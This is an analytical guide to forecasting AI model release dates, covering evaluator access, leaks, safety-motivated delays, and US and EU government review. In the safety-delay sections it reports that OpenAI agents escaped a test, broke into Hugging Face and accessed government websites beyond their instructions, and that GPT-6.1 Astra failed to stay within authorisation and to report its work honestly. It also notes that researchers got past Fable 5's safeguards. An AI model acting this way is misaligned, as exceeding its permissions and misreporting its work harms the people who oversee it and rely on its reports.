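| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, gets access | 12 days | 3 working days (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio starts testing | 21 days | 8 days |

The figure for GPT-4 is mostly of historical interest. It counts from the recruitment of testers, not from their access to the model, and it comes from a time when OpenAI released a flagship about once a year. By February 2026 outside testers were getting only days, which thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, considered too little. Testers could get more time again if governments require longer tests.

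SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days and finished on 9 April, but the model came out on 23 April. A forecaster who assumed the model would launch as soon as testing ended would have predicted a date two weeks too early.

For the six models from GPT-5 onwards, the time from testers' first access to launch ranged from 7 to 28 days. Three of the six launched within 14 days, so someone who heard about the access on its first day could have put the chance of a launch in that time at about 50%. The chance is higher for someone who learns that testers have a model but not when they got it, because they may have had it for a while. The six waits add up to 94 days, and 72 of those days fell within the last 14 before a launch, which gives a probability of 77%. Moving from 38% to 77% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5, so the ratio of 4 in the worked example is realistic for a sign of this quality.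 The true ratio is probably somewhat below 5, because the list leaves out any model that a developer dropped after outsiders had tested it.

Forecasters seldom hear about testing in time to use it in a forecast. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account, which doesn't say when access began. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep that date private, since competitors could infer from it that a launch was close. As a result, METR's reports on o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are all dated the day the model launched, according to the list of evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

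GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. METR published its report on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI gave the model to what it called trusted partners (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The report came early enough to be useful for forecasting general release, which followed 13 days later, but the limited release was also public by then and was a more obvious sign.

Evidence from later in 2026 is thinner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI did not have time to complete some of its tests of the model, so short testing periods seem to have continued. A tester's absence is now only weak evidence that no launch is coming, because Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly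 the same access to its systems as its own risk staff (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). If METR always has access to Anthropic's models, its access no longer indicates that a launch is near.

### Names in software and anonymous models

Developers have to prepare their apps for a new model before launch, and people who inspect the code sometimes find the model's name. In April 2025 the news site BleepingComputer found references to o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high in the code of ChatGPT's website, according to Tweakers' *Broncode van OpenAI-website noemt komst o3-, o4-mini en o4-mini-high-modellen*. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. A name in a live product probably means the launch is days or a few weeks away, because developers have little reason to add it much earlier.

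The names can still mislead. Tweakers described three new models, but o4-mini-high turned out to be o4-mini set to reason for longer. A forecaster estimating how many models OpenAI would release that month could have counted one too many. Names can also be placeholders, and a company can easily remove them. Names that became products get more attention afterwards than those that didn't, so a forecaster who relies on memory will overestimate the likelihood ratio. Keeping a list of every name found avoids this.

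Developers also enter unreleased models in public rankings under invented names. About two weeks before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Arena, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had been testing GPT-4o there. An anonymous entry shows that a developer has a model good enough to compare with released products, often a few weeks before launch. Observers can only guess who made it from its style or answers, and those guesses are unreliable. The developer may also be comparing several versions and release only one, or none.

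### Statements and leaks about dates

Executives know the schedule but tend to describe it vaguely. Before the o3 launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that o3 and o4-mini would arrive in the coming weeks and GPT-5 within a few months. Both statements were correct, and GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3. But "a few months" could have meant anything from two to six, so the statement did little to settle a forecasting question with an end-of-June deadline. A forecaster should turn such phrases into a range of dates and give more weight to a statement that names a day, such as Moonshot's for the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

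Leaked dates are more precise and often less reliable. On 25 July 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *OpenAI下一代模型，被曝8月提前上线* (2026) that GPT-6 would probably come out in August. The date came from one account on X, which claimed that OpenAI had moved the launch forward from September. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

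The leak missed by three days, and a question about a launch by the end of August would have resolved to no. The account correctly said that OpenAI would skip versions 5.7 to 5.9. Its only mistake was saying that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to launch in September, but that was the one claim that mattered for the forecast. A leaker's good record on names and features is therefore a poor reason to trust their dates.

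### Counting one rumour twice

A rumour often reaches a forecaster through several channels. Suppose someone with a prior of 38% had seen the post on X, given it a likelihood ratio of 4 and moved to 71%. If they then read 新智元's article and multiplied by 4 again, the odds would rise to 9.8 and the probability to 91%. But the article took its date from the post, so it added no new information about OpenAI's plans and the probability should have stayed at 71%.

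The ratio for a second report should be calculated given that the first has already appeared. If an outlet repeats 90% of such posts whether or not they are true, the ratio is 90/90, or 1, and the forecast does not change. If the outlet checks with its own source and publishes 60% of true rumours and 40% of false ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 79%. It helps to trace a new article's links back to the original claim before updating on it.

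Signs from different sources can also overlap. Altman had already announced o3 when its name appeared in ChatGPT's code, so the discovery was less surprising than it would have been on its own. It still deserved some weight because it suggested that engineers were getting the product ready. The Erlang model already accounts for the time since the last launch, so a forecaster who raises the probability of a release because a model is "overdue" counts that time twice.

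Names in code, testing and executives' statements can all follow from one plan inside the company, and this overlap is the hardest to see. If the plan changes, they all become misleading. Before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, any signs of preparation would have pointed to a launch that never came. If one in ten planned launches misses the deadline because the company cancels or postpones it, a forecaster who knows the plan perfectly should still give only a 90% probability of launch by the deadline.

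## Allowing for delays that companies justify by safety

A company can train a model and prepare its launch, then hold it back because the model did badly in safety tests. A safety delay is a postponed or restricted release for which the developer or a government cites safety or security as the reason. Governments ask for some of these delays, as the American government did with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and companies choose others. To allow for the delays that companies choose, a forecaster has to estimate how often they happen and how long they last.

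### Past delays

| Model | Planned date | Stated reason | What the company held back | What it did meanwhile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | None given | Spam and offensive text | Weights of the full model | Published larger versions in steps | Full weights after nine months |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI, 2025) | Mid-July | More safety tests | Weights | Tested high-risk areas | Weights on 5 August |
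| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | None given | Skill at exploiting software flaws | General access | Gave access to selected partners | Fable 5 reached the public on 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | None given | Possibly critical hacking ability | Release and some internal work | Secured its research systems | Release began on 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | October | Exceeding its instructions | Release | Paused training of its top models | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
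| Next base model (Anthropic, 2026) | Training from November | Security and alignment | Start of training | Moved staff to safety work | Training from January at the earliest |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version. One of its fears was that people would use the full model to flood the internet with spam, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay by the software analyst firm RedMonk. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It had never given a planned release date, so nobody can say how much of the nine months was delay.

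TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also held back the company's first model, Claude, in summer 2022 to keep testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week. The company needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", he wrote in a post quoted in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI had already postponed the model in June, but Altman said then that researchers had found something worth waiting for. He cited safety only for the second delay, which may have had more than one cause. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели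 ИИ*, a Russian news report, adds that Aidan Clark, a research vice-president, wanted more time to perfect the model. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late.

The length of the Mythos delay depends on which release counts as its end. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He was probably counting the launch of Fable 5 as the end, which came 105 days after the first internal use on 24 February and 63 days after the release to partners on 7 April. But Mythos Preview itself was still not public in late June, so a forecasting question that named it would have remained unresolved.

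OpenAI's largest safety delay of the summer began on 7 August 2026. Fiegerman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* that the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and that Altman wrote that a safe launch would take "a little longer". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cited a July incident in which its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The release began 27 days after Altman's post. The account on X that had predicted an August launch may therefore have known the real plan before the pause changed it.

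Standart's Bulgarian report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* says that the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working exploit, and that OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists a version with fewer restrictions. A forecasting question about whether "Astra" was public would have resolved to yes in September, but one about whether its full cyber capabilities were public would not have.

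Seven weeks after the August announcement, OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. Jain said such persistence makes a model more useful, but may also lead it to do things nobody authorised.

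OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites (Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after holding back its predecessor.

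### Anthropic's two delays in November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes rules for governments to impose on frontier developers and describes steps that Anthropic had already taken. Those steps included two delays, which much of the news coverage treated as one.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports the pause in those words but then applies the six weeks to the public release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, describes the pretraining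 delay correctly, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes it from the release pause.

If a main training run takes about seven and a half months, delaying its start from mid-November to January moves its end from early July 2027 to mid-August. The delay lowers the chance of a new generation of Claude by next summer, but it has almost no effect on the chance of another Opus or Fable model this winter, because Anthropic can make those by training existing models further.

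The release pause could affect this winter's launches. The regular-schedule formula gave a 64% chance that Anthropic would launch another Opus or Fable model by the end of 2026. Amodei gave no end date for the pause, and it is unclear from the wording whether it began before or after Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that the pause still covers the next model and will last past the end of the year should halve the estimate to 32%. Knowing only that Anthropic had delayed a model by six weeks would not have justified so large a change.

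### Testing whether safety is the real reason

Knowing the real reason for a delay helps predict when it will end. If a model failed a safety test, the delay ends when the developer fixes the problem or abandons the model. If the developer lacks the chips to serve customers, the delay ends when more chips arrive, whatever reason the developer gave publicly. A safety explanation is more credible if the company names the criterion the model failed, does work that needs the extra time, limits its own use of the model too, and loses something by waiting. It is less credible if the company has an obvious commercial motive to wait.

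| Test | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Anthropic's next base model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named criterion | Yes, the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold | No, only a higher general standard |
| Work that needs the time | Yes, moving research to secured systems | Yes, new secured clusters and more than 100 staff moved |
| Internal use limited | Yes, OpenAI paused some training and other work | Yes, nobody can use a model before its training |
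| Cost | Delayed research and more computing for monitoring | Some weeks of its lead |
| Commercial motive | None obvious | Possibly, since Anthropic had just sold shares to the public |

OpenAI's August delay passes every test. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI had a motive to announce strict measures because it had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face break-in, but it could have announced them without stopping its own research.

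Anthropic's training delay is harder to judge. Amodei said that no security incident caused it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and was setting up restricted clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal. Moving senior staff from building models to protecting them is expensive and takes time, so the delay easily passes the second test.

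Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The essay appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading, and the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it appeared. Some of that rise may have come from funds that track MSCI's stock indexes, which had to buy the shares at the same close.

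Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, and presents the later announcement of this old fact as a sign of marketing. But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more credible, because the company listed it among the risks to investors before it had a share price to raise, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences. The delay is therefore probably real, though an outsider still can't check its length or how much of it the safety work required.

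GPT-6.1 Astra falls between these two. OpenAI named the failed criterion but published no score or threshold with its statement. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez noted that OpenAI had not said publicly what "scope and authorisation" meant, and Andrea Baronchelli said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that misreports its work is a worse product. The commercial cost was modest because the original GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and GPT-6.1 Sol came out the next day.

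Barez wanted independent oversight of such decisions. The evaluators Anthropic has let into the company could provide some, but Zvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies were giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they had promised. Until that changes, the best evidence of a company's motives is what it does to its own disadvantage.

### Waits between launch and weights

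RedMonk found that the delays between an open-weight model's launch and the publication of its weights seem to be getting longer. It attributes the early delays largely or entirely to safety reviews and considers recent ones much more likely to be commercial. For example, some American companies fear that rivals will train other models on the outputs of their published models, which is called distillation.

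The typical wait also depends on the developer's country. Chinese developers usually publish weights within 10 to 14 days, while American ones have often taken 100 days or more, if they publish at all. Meta had no wait for Llama 2, took 96 days for Llama 3.1, and never published the weights of Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model. In August 2026 it announced a small model called Muse Glimmer with weights "coming soon", then announced a newer version before publishing the first one's weights.

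The evidence for a lengthening trend comes mostly from Meta, and part of it is doubtful. The 96-day wait for Llama 3.1 matches the time between April 2024, when Meta previewed its largest model while still training it, and the release in July. If RedMonk counted from the preview, most of that wait was development time. Recent releases also provide evidence against both patterns. Moonshot's waits of 11 and 12 days for its two latest Kimi models show no clear lengthening, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on launch day.

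Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026, citing safety. Two weeks is within RedMonk's normal range for Chinese developers and only two or three days longer than Moonshot's waits. The safety review may have been real, but it added little to the usual wait. Forecasters can therefore start by assuming that a Chinese company will publish a model's weights 10 to 14 days after launch, even if the company mentions safety. American companies' waits range from zero to indefinite, so a stated deadline is much more useful than an average.

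### Whether delays reduce the risk

The argument for delay is that capabilities are improving faster than the means of controlling them. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. Even a short delay can be useful if the company uses it for specific work. During its August pause, OpenAI isolated untrusted code, restricted its research systems' internet access and extended its monitoring. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, which gave them time to find flaws in their own software before attackers could use the model.

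AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding back only the public release. Its main concern is a company using a new model internally to build a stronger one. If the first model has goals that its developers didn't intend, it could pass them on to its successor before anyone outside the company has studied either. Delaying the public release doesn't prevent this. It also gives governments, independent researchers and the public less time to understand what AI can do, and concentrates the most capable systems in a few companies.

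The highest public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If a company's internal models improve at the same rate during a 105-day delay, those models gain 14 × 105/365, or about four points, while the public gets nothing new. That is roughly two-thirds of the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. If the company improves its models twice as fast, the gain is about eight points.

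The same author accepts that delaying release reduces the misuse of new models in the short term. Public release also lets competitors use a model in their own AI research, which could speed up the whole field. The author considers this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, and tentatively recommends delaying it only if the company also slows development and internal use.

By that standard, the Mythos restriction was the wrong kind of delay, because Anthropic's staff used the model throughout. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's training delay fit the recommendation better. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. But the 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Tech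 Trenches notes that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

Which side is right depends mainly on the danger in question. Delaying a public release directly protects against outsiders who would use the model to attack computer systems, because they can't use it until it comes out, but it doesn't protect against a model that is dangerous inside the company.

### Adding a delay to the forecast

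Let F(t) be the chance that a model comes out within t days if there is no safety delay. Let q be the chance of a delay and D its length in days. With probability 1 − q nothing holds the model back, and its chance of coming out by day t is F(t). With probability q there is a delay, so the model comes out by day t only if it would otherwise have come out D days earlier. The chance of that is F(t − D). Together:

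F'(t) = (1 − q)F(t) + qF(t − D)

With Anthropic's average interval of 29 days, F(30) is 64.5%. If q is 20% and D is 42 days, a delayed model can't come out within 30 days, so F(−12) is zero and the second term disappears. The chance of a release in that time falls to 0.8 × 64.5%, or about 52%.

| Deadline | No delay | q = 20%, D = 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 38% | 31% |
| 30 days | 64% | 52% |
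| 60 days | 87% | 79% |
| 90 days | 96% | 93% |

If the deadline falls before the delay would end, only q affects the result, whether the delay lasts six weeks or six months. For later deadlines, the length of the delay also matters, because a delayed model may still arrive in time.

Some delays end in cancellation, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did. If c is the chance of cancellation, the formula becomes:

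F'(t) = (1 − q − c)F(t) + qF(t − D)

With q at 15% and c at 5%, the 90-day chance falls from 93% to 89%, and the 30-day chance stays at 52%. This version suits a question about one named model. If the question is about any new model from the company, a replacement such as GPT-6.2 Astra would also count, so it is more accurate to treat the cancellation as a long delay.

The formula can also count the same delays twice. Anthropic's 29-day average comes from releases between February and June 2026, when the company was already holding Mythos back, so past delays have probably lengthened some of the intervals. The full value of q is appropriate for a forecast based on a planned or leaked launch date, because such a date normally allows for no delay. If the forecast uses a base rate instead, q should cover only the increase in delays since the start of the data. For example, if the share of launches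 that run late has risen from 10% to 20% since then, q is about 10% and the 30-day chance is 58%.

### Estimating how often delays happen

The lists of Anthropic and OpenAI releases from 5 February to 17 November 2026 contain 20 launches, including Sonnet 5.5. Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra had no general release of their own in that count, and adding them gives 22 models. Three of the 22 (14%) had a known safety delay that the company chose itself: Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

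Three cases are too few to make that percentage reliable. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary delayed model and one imaginary on-time model before dividing. This gives (3 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 17%, and the same method gives an 80% range for q of about 8% to 27%. If any delay would last past the deadline, that range puts the chance of an Anthropic release within 30 days between 47% and 59%.

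The true figure could be higher because companies choose which delays to disclose. A developer that postpones a launch before announcing a date needn't tell anyone. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the August slowdown one of the first times a developer had publicly held back development for security reasons, which suggests earlier ones may have gone unannounced. Amodei's essay says Anthropic pushed back "some model launches" but doesn't name them. If there were two and neither is among the three known cases, q rises to between 21% and 23%, depending on whether those models are already in the count of 22. If companies disclose only half of their safety delays, the three known cases imply a total of six, or 27%.

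Companies may also blame safety for delays that have other causes. The real cause matters much less for predicting a launch date than for judging a company's sincerity, because the model is late either way. A forecaster only needs to avoid counting the same delay twice, such as once for safety and again for a shortage of chips.

The risk also varies between models. All three known delays affected a company's most capable line, and none affected Sonnet or Sol. Of the seven Mythos Preview, Fable and Astra launches, three (43%) were delayed. Choosing this group after seeing which models ran late exaggerates the difference, so more cautious estimates are about 30% for a new top model and 10% for a cheaper one. If the question doesn't specify which kind, 20% is reasonable.

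Written safety policies are a poor substitute for this count. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of safety measures before it had models that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the promised detailed definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and it had changed the rules in October 2024. A forecaster who had treated the original commitment as binding would have predicted a delay that did not happen.

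The five delays since 2025 to a release or its weights lasted about 14 days (GLM-5.3), 20 days (OpenAI's open-weight model), 27 days (GPT-6 Astra), 50 days (GPT-6.1 Astra, counted to its replacement) and 105 days (Mythos, counted from first internal use to Fable 5). The average is 43 days, close to the 42 in the example, but the median is only 27. Hidden delays are probably shorter, because long ones are harder to conceal.

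Because the lengths vary so much, it is better to calculate F(t − D) for each of the five and average the results than to use one typical length. With q at 20%, averaging raises the 30-day chance from 52% to 55% and the 60-day chance from 79% to 80%. Once a company has announced a delay, q is 1 and only the length is uncertain. Someone who heard on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra needed "a little longer" could have used the earlier cases to estimate a delay of a few weeks, which would have been about right.

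## Allowing for government review and orders

Governments can delay a model that its developer is ready to release, and they can make a developer withdraw one that is already public. The US government did both in June 2026. A forecaster needs to treat the two separately, because a withdrawal interrupts access without changing the release date.

### The American review framework

President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the current system, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, then work with officials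 to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, which can come well before general release, though news reports often describe them only as a period before release. If a developer uses all 30 days and then gives its partners two weeks, the public gets the model 44 days after the government did. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer can offer fewer or none. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for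 the full 30.

Officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to people who described the meetings for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The companies could not photograph or scan the document, so even they are essentially relying on memory. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that there was still no public answer to which models the framework covers.

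Officials want companies to submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The framework also limits use of the model by the developer's own staff during the review. Both make a delay more likely, because a company can't easily finish the model while officials are testing it.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that this includes Chinese ones. A day after the meeting, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models. An extension would probably not affect Moonshot or Alibaba, because the system depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a person familiar with the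 discussions said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A forecaster can therefore ignore the American review when predicting when the next Kimi model's weights will be released. American developers of open-weight models face more uncertainty, since some don't know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

The first known review under the framework was of GPT-6 Astra. Altman called the process productive and said of taking part, "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. OpenAI was holding Astra back for its own reasons from 7 August to 3 September, so the review probably overlapped with that delay and may not have lengthened it. Outsiders can't tell how many other models have been reviewed. Neither the companies nor the government must publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework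 for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government took its strongest action ten days after the order, without using the voluntary route. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

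| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls |
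| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

The order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off American customers as well.

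The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. The government feared that attackers could do the same. An unnamed White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), the company suggested the order resulted from a "misunderstanding". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

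Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back on different terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's decision on 26 June did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. A question about whether Anthropic would restore "both models" by 1 July would have been hard to resolve, because Mythos 5 was available again but only to a few users.

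An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export-control law is a strained basis for such an order. The category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025. A court might therefore overturn a similar order, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 19 days Anthropic spent negotiating to get Fable 5 back.

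### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released it only to a small group of partners.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and started a limited preview |
| 7 July | OpenAI announced that the public launch would be on 9 July |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public |

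Altman wrote on 26 June that the limited preview was "at the request of the US government" and replaced the open launch OpenAI had planned for that day. Because the planned date is known, the length of the delay is unusually clear, at 13 days. The first users were partners the government had approved, and they could use the model only through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

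The government was worried about GPT-5.6's cybersecurity abilities. The Commerce Department agreed to the public launch after its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. Nextgov could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime (*OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026). OpenAI objected that the delay kept the best tools away from developers and companies. It complied because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release, but it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

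The delay caused at least one set of forecasts to miss. In mid-May, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a public release by 30 June at roughly 80% to 89%, according to the developer blog Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI was ready by then, as the traders expected, but the model came out nine days after that date. One miss doesn't show that 85% was a bad forecast, and Trump had not yet signed the order in mid-May. The same forecast would have been harder to justify in late June, after the government had made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

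### Whether the system amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But two weeks after the government punished Anthropic with export controls, OpenAI agreed to the government's request and waited for approval. Conner infers that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's punishment.

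Writers with different politics reached the same conclusion. An analyst called the order "de facto involuntary" licensing when Trump signed it, and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) considered the prediction confirmed by the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approval.

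The administration rejects the description. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. No law required OpenAI to wait, so in that sense the administration is right. But no developer is known to have launched a model against the government's wishes since June 2026. Once officials have asked for a hold, the chance of a general release before they agree is therefore close to zero.

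### The European figure of 20 business days

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) also agree to give the teams evaluating their most capable models enough time to do the work. The Code's figure for most model evaluations is 20 business days, or four weeks, which looks like a delay.

The figure is how long evaluators should have, and a developer can provide that time before a model is ready to launch. Several teams can work at once, and they can start on an early version while training continues. A developer that begins four weeks of evaluation five weeks before its planned launch doesn't have to delay the launch. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by about the time of release, but they don't have to wait for the office's approval. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But the law behind it, the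 EU's AI Act, lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is closer to what happened to Fable 5.

Past launches also suggest that adding 20 business days to a forecast would be a mistake. In miclchen's list of testing dates, only one of the six models from GPT-5 onwards came out at least 28 days after the listed outside testers got access. Developers may still have followed the Code, because their own staff could have been testing for longer.

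### Writing questions that a government can't make ambiguous

GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 were both in the news at the end of June 2026, and neither was available to the public on the last day of the month. Even so, the same questions resolve differently for the two models:

| Question, with a deadline of 30 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Will the developer announce the model? | Yes, 26 June | Yes, 9 June |
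| Will any outside customer be able to use it? | Yes, 26 June | Yes, 9 June |
| Will the developer release it to the general public? | No, 9 July | Yes, 9 June |
| Will the developer withdraw it after general release? | No | Yes, 12 June |
| Will the public be able to use it on 30 June? | No | No, restored 1 July |

Asking whether GPT-5.6 would "launch" by 30 June would have been too imprecise. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which announced the limited preview, uses the word "launches" for the model, so the question could reasonably have resolved to yes. A better question, which resolves to no, is "Will any adult in the United States be able to sign up for and use GPT-5.6, without individual approval, by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 30 June 2026?"

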